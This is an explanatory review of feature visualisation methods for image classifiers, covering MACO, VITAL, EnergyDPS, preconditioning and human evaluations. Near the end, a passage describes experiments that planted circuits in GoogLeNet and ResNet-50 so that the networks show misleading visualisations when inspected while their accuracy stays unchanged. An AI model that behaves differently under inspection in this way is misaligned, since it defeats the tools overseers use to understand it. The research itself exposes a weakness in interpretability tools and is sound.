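Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to split some polysemantic units in the early layers of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) into purer features. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extended this work to modules 4a to 4e. Gorton has also reported finding interpretable features in the network's final layer. If this is right, that layer contains features people can recognise, even though visualisations of its single channels look like collages.

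*SALVE* comes closer to testing the images. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the final averaged layer of a ResNet-18, the counterpart of GoogLeNet's averaged 5b channels. Starting from noise, maximising one feature first produced round shapes and then objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Such features also affect what the network recognises. When *SALVE* weakened the connections of the equivalent feature for churches, the network almost completely stopped recognising churches but still recognised the other classes.

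The golf ball is less impressive than it looks, however. The network had been fine-tuned on Imagenette, which has only ten easily distinguished classes, and a single feature dominated for each class. Maximising the golf ball feature is therefore almost the same as maximising the golf ball logit, and logits often give recognisable images. A feature shared between classes would be a harder test. *SALVE* describes one that responds to towers on both churches and old petrol pumps, but illustrates it with photographs rather than a feature visualisation.

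Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (*PURE*, 2024) separate the subjects a unit responds to without training a second model. They trace which parts of the lower layers contribute when the unit responds to each kind of image, and treat each set of connections as a separate "virtual" unit. For unit 55 in layer 4e, one virtual unit might respond to cats and another to cars. One could then visualise the whole unit and each virtual unit in the same network with the same settings. If the virtual units gave clear images and the whole unit gave a collage, the mixture of subjects would be the cause.

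*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared single units with features from methods such as sparse autoencoders. In three experiments with 560 participants, the features were easier to interpret, and their advantage was greatest in the deepest layers, as expected if deep units are poor targets. But a feature that is easy to understand from photographs can still be hard to visualise by gradient ascent.

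Zhou and colleagues visualised features of this kind for DINOv3, and raters gave the images low marks for a clear shared subject. Purer targets were not enough to produce clear pictures, though they may still have been an improvement on the raw units, which the study did not visualise in the same way.

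## Which methods bring recognisable objects back, and what does their success show?

Zhou and colleagues got much clearer images of the same DINOv3 features when they replaced MACO with a method that has a stronger image prior. Every method that brings recognisable objects back changes something specific about the search, so its results also test an explanation of what went wrong. Olah and colleagues place these methods on a scale from unrestricted search, which produces adversarial examples, to search that can only choose among real photographs. Stronger restrictions make the images more realistic, but they also make it harder to tell which parts come from the network.

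### Penalising high frequencies

The most direct remedy for speckle is to subtract a penalty for it from the activation. A common penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Another approach blurs the image slightly after every step, which amounts to a penalty on each grating according to its frequency. Blurring multiplies the strength xₖ of grating k by a factor bₖ, which is close to 1 for coarse gratings and smaller for fine ones. If each step first adds an amount g to every grating, the strength levels off at

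xₖ = bₖ g / (1 − bₖ).

This is 99g for a coarse grating with a factor of 0.99 and g for a fine one with a factor of 0.5, so the fine grating stays 99 times weaker however long the search runs.

Edges also need high frequencies, so the penalty favours blurred outlines over sharp ones. If a row of pixels jumps from black (0) to white (1), the squared differences add up to 1. If it changes in ten steps of 0.1, they add up to only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges better, but *Feature Visualization* describes this as only a slight improvement.

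Removing speckle often does not reveal a complete object underneath. The smoothed reconstructions from AlexNet's deepest layers had little noise but still contained several flamingos.

### Random transformations

Random transformations change what the search maximises. Instead of f(x), it maximises

average of f(τ(x)),

where τ is a random shift, rotation or change of size. An image scores well only if it still activates the unit after small disturbances.

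For a linear unit, averaging over random shifts weakens fine stripes far more than broad ones. Suppose the image shifts sideways by up to 16 pixels in either direction, which gives 33 equally likely positions. If the stripes alternate at every pixel, their effect on the unit has one sign in 17 positions and the opposite sign in the other 16, so on average only 1/33 of it remains. A stripe pattern that repeats once across a 224-pixel image keeps 96% of its effect. Rotation disturbs fine patterns further, because turning the image by 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 9 pixels.

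Transformations test whether the noise depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid. Some of it evidently does, since random shifts reduced the artefacts in DeepDream. But high-frequency patterns still appear in visualisations of vision transformers after many transformations, which suggests that these networks respond to the patterns over a range of positions. An output that depends on an average over the whole image could easily respond this way, because a fine texture can raise the average wherever it appears.

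### Preconditioning and the standard recipe

The standard recipe combines random transformations with preconditioning, which means taking the steps of the search in different coordinates. Write the image as x = Az, where z holds the new coordinates and A is an invertible matrix. The gradient with respect to z is

Aᵀ∇f(x).

Since A is invertible, this is zero exactly when ∇f(x) is zero, so both searches have the same peaks. Preconditioning changes which direction is steepest and how fast the search moves, so it can lead to a different peak.

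The recipe uses coordinates that vary independently in photographs. It represents spatial patterns as gratings, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy. A pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and switched to colour coordinates without them. The search uses the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.05. To avoid edge artefacts, it pads the image by 16 pixels on each side before each round of random shifts, rotations and changes of size, then crops the padding off.

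Preconditioning adds no preference to the quantity being maximised. So when it alone produces a better image, the network already responded strongly to that image, and plain gradient ascent had failed to find it. Direct ascent synthesis supports the same conclusion for CLIP.

Olah and colleagues are unsure whether preconditioning leads to different local maxima or only reaches the same ones faster. Plain gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it may just be very slow. On the other hand, preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other regularisation.

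Preconditioning appears to help very little in newer networks. Fel and colleagues compared the standard recipe, which uses preconditioning, with a search that used the same ten transformations but adjusted pixels directly. They used activations inside the network to measure how far the images were from photographs of the intended class. Compared with the pixel search, preconditioning reduced this distance by only 3% to 5% in two vision transformers and ResNet50V2, while their own method, MACO, reduced it by 21% to 43%.

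### Fixing magnitudes and optimising phases

MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation) separates the magnitude r and phase φ of every grating:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}).

The method sets r to the average magnitudes of natural images and adjusts only φ, which halves the number of values to optimise. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's total energy, so the search can't raise the activation by increasing the contrast. Fel and colleagues replace the ten transformations with two. They add faint random noise and enlarge a random crop, which covers about a quarter of the image on average. They run the search for 256 steps.

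MACO also produces a transparency map by averaging the gradients from all the steps. It makes the parts of the image with small average gradients transparent, since the search changed them least.

Fel and colleagues then removed the components of MACO one by one, using class logits of FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts different patch sizes. The plausibility score again measures distance from photographs of the class.

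| Method | Plausibility score (lower is better) | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency map | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Standard Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

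Removing the transformations from the Fourier method raised the logit from 3.22 to 12.4 but made the images less plausible. The images that activate the output most are therefore not the most natural ones, so a method that finds natural images produces images with lower activation.

When neither method used transformations, fixing the magnitudes improved the plausibility score by about 4% but worsened the Fréchet distance by about 4%. The logit, at 11.7, was nearly as high as with the other method. The search can evidently activate a class strongly by arranging the phases, even with only a natural amount of each frequency. Removing excess high-frequency energy therefore doesn't solve the problem, although the excess is a sign of it.

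Much of MACO's advantage seems to come from the random crops, whose removal caused the largest increase in the Fréchet distance. But this result may depend on the order of removal, and the experiment covers only one network. The crops may also explain why Görgün and colleagues found that MACO's images repeat the same pattern. When the network receives only part of the image at each step, an image scores better if every part contains evidence for the class.

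Fel and colleagues also included MACO images, with or without transparency, in their study of 174 participants, who predicted which of two partly hidden photographs would activate a class output more. (They had excluded 17 others who scored significantly below chance.)

The odds of a correct answer were 2.0 times as high with transparent MACO images as with no visualisations, and 2.5 times as high with ordinary MACO images. Both versions of MACO also did significantly better than the standard recipe.

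This is good evidence that MACO conveys more about the class. But a participant who recognises a llama in the visualisation only has to choose the photograph in which the llama is more visible, and the word "llama" might have helped just as much. Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network. A visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal an unexpected cue that a network relies on.

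### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, starts from a set of reference photographs, normally 50. It adjusts a synthetic image until the activations it produces in several layers have a similar distribution to those of the references, rather than maximising a unit. The references for a class are random photographs from that class, and those for a hidden unit are the patches of different photographs that activate the unit most.

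VITAL sorts each channel's activations for the synthetic image and compares them with the sorted activations for the reference photographs. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations (3, 5, 2, 4) for the synthetic image and sorted reference values of (0, 0, 1, 8). VITAL assigns the largest reference value to the position with the largest synthetic value, the next largest to the next, and so on. The targets are therefore (0, 8, 0, 1), and the search reduces the average squared difference between the synthetic activations and these targets, which is initially (9 + 9 + 4 + 9)/4 = 7.75.

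This discourages repetition, because the channel must be strongly active at as many positions as in the photographs, and no more. It does not constrain where those positions are. This is consistent with Görgün and colleagues' finding that VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, such as the parts of an ambulance.

They made three visualisations for each ImageNet class and asked CLIP to choose among the class names. The results for ResNet50 were:

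| Images | ResNet50 chooses the intended class | CLIP chooses it first | CLIP has it among its first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.30% | 6.73% | 18.27% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 29.73% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% | 55.20% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 92.56% |
| Photographs | – | 69.11% | 92.23% |

DeepInversion maximises the class score while also matching feature statistics. It does much better than MACO but much worse than VITAL, and it depends heavily on generating many images together. When it generated one image at a time instead of 64, CLIP classified only 4.73% of the images correctly.

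The two methods at the top of the table may be capable of better results. Görgün and colleagues ran the Fourier method with MACO's two transformations instead of the full standard recipe. ResNet50 itself recognised only 29% of their MACO images, yet in Fel and colleagues' tests, six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for ResNet50V2. The networks and image sizes differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that the settings matter a great deal.

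Results for hidden units are another reason for caution. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images for 90 units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The chance that a random synthetic image activated the unit more than a random photograph from this set was 0.31 for the Fourier method, 0.26 for MACO and 0.56 for VITAL. The Fourier method and MACO are supposed to maximise activation, but their images usually activated the units less than the photographs did, so their searches probably did not work well on these units.

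VITAL's images were also easier for people to interpret. In one study, 58 participants first rated how well class visualisations matched a given word, then how well visualisations of each hidden unit matched photographs that activate it. VITAL received far more high ratings than the other methods in both parts. In the third part, participants described each image in their own words without knowing the class. The median similarity between their descriptions and the correct class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion.

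The third part is the most convincing because participants had no hint. The second part gives VITAL an advantage because the method makes its images by matching the same kind of photographs that participants used to judge them.

Görgün and colleagues also tested VITAL with different layers of ResNet50. Matching only early layers reproduced colours and textures, while matching deeper layers produced more of the object's shape but also more high-frequency noise. Matching just the first and last blocks was enough for a good image. This fits the evidence from metamers that deep activations alone leave much of the image undetermined. Standard visualisations produce unnatural activations in early layers, and VITAL corrects them, although it uses photographs to do so.

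### Generative models as image priors

A generative model restricts the search much more than a fixed spectrum does. For example, the generator of a generative adversarial network turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z), and the search adjusts z to maximise f(G(z)). By the chain rule, the gradient is

Jᵀ∇f(G(z)),

where J describes how each pixel changes with each number in z. Any part of the input gradient at right angles to all the changes that the generator can make disappears. If G has learned to produce only natural-looking images, the search cannot add speckle even when speckle would raise the activation.

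Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs. The steps are:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the clean image behind the noise.
3. Take the model's usual step towards a less noisy image.
4. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises the chosen feature's activation on the predicted clean image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

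This approximates drawing an image from the tilted distribution. Zhou and colleagues tested it on the same 100 DINOv3 features as MACO, at similar average activations (16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO). The four human raters, who did not know which method had made each set of images, gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 out of 4 and MACO 1.92. Two AI models, from OpenAI and Google, also preferred EnergyDPS.

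The individual raters disagreed about how large the difference was:

| Method | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

These scores average 2.02 and 2.88, slightly different from the published averages. Every rater preferred EnergyDPS, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the difference, which would be only about 0.3 points without the third rater.

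Because the activations were similar, the comparison shows that an image can produce high activation without looking like noise. Still, the deepest layer tested seems harder to visualise. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.72 in layer 5, 0.58 in layer 20 and 0.43 in layer 25. MACO stayed between 0.42 and 0.44, so by this measure the diffusion model had almost no advantage by layer 25. On a second quality measure, EnergyDPS still scored clearly better in all three layers.

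### What would show that the object came from the network?

A method that uses photographs or a generator could produce a convincing dog even if the unit being visualised responds only to fur. The risk is clearest in VITAL's class images. Their objective contains the activations of the reference photographs and two smoothness terms, but not the class logit, so only the choice of photographs determines which class the method visualises.

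Görgün and colleagues tested how much the generated images depend on these reference photographs by adding some from other classes. With 20 added, the share of generated images that CLIP named correctly fell from 66.62% to 47.30%, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.93% of them to the intended class. The clarity of the object therefore depends on the reference photographs, and the network's own classification does not measure it.

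VITAL does more than copy photographs, because its image has to reproduce activations inside the network and can only include what those layers preserve. Görgün and colleagues also tried weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the target unit, as they normally do for hidden units. For the mushroom class "agaric", the weighted version showed only the cap and the colour of the spores. Comparing the weighted and unweighted images gives better evidence about the class output than either image alone, because both use the same photographs.

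Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with both a DINOv3 feature and a CLIP score for how well the image matched a description of a great white shark. As they increased the CLIP score from about 4 to 41, the subject of the images changed, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally strongly, and something other than the feature may determine which of them appears.

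Changing the prior while keeping the feature fixed can help show what the feature contributes. Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on human faces. The average QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort explanations. But QualiCLIP measures image quality, so we can't tell from this result whether a feature for wings still produced wings. If models trained on very different photographs produced the same object, the feature would be the most likely source of that object.

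The opposite test keeps the prior and changes the target. Zhou and colleagues used the same diffusion model to visualise 100 single units of DINOv3 and 100 features from their own method, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. An AI model rated how clearly the images for each unit or feature shared a subject. The units averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90, and 74% of the features scored above 2.5, compared with 28% of the units. The diffusion model cannot explain this difference, since it was the same for both. Agreement between images that start from different noise is also evidence for the target's influence, because a prior that covers all of ImageNet would not be expected to produce the same subject four times.

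Robust networks and direct ascent synthesis give recognisable images without reference photographs or a generator. These results show that recognisable objects can come from the network itself, but they can't settle what a hidden unit of an ordinary network detects.

Even a clear picture from the network under study can misrepresent what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs, but to doughnuts when the circuit detects a feature visualisation in progress. The visualisation therefore shows a doughnut. The detector was right 99.49% of the time, because synthetic images differ from photographs at every stage of the search. Making this change to the whole last layer reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

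A second experiment made all 512 channels of a ResNet-50 layer produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. Each channel had an added component that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything photographs produce, so a visualisation that stays within the natural range would not trigger it. This gives methods like EnergyDPS an advantage unrelated to how realistic their images look.

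### Do visualisations help people more than photographs do?

A visualisation can also be useful by helping people predict what a unit will do. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants predicted what GoogLeNet channels would do better from photographs than from synthetic images, and they answered faster and more confidently. When they saw only one example image, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than others, and channels chosen for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier to predict than random ones.

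That task might favour photographs, because participants had to choose between photographs. The main argument for optimisation is that it separates what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it, as with dumbbells and arms. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each copy. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

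| What participants saw first | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the channel | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| Nothing | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63% without any example images. The two researchers who had designed the experiment scored about the same as the online participants, so it is unlikely that the participants were careless or misunderstood the task. However, the square was a crude tool because it often could not cover exactly the part of the photograph that mattered.

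These results are for the standard recipe, and newer methods might do better. Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test with 42 participants, four class outputs and nine hidden units of ResNet50. For the hidden units, accuracy was 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. But they did not test people without visualisations, so some of these high scores may reflect easy questions. In a pilot for the MACO study, participants without visualisations were right 83% of the time before Fel and colleagues moved the covering squares to make the task harder.

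Neither the MACO study nor the VITAL study included a comparison group that saw photographs. This is the most important comparison for VITAL because the method begins by collecting the 50 patches that activate a hidden unit most strongly, and people could be shown those patches instead.
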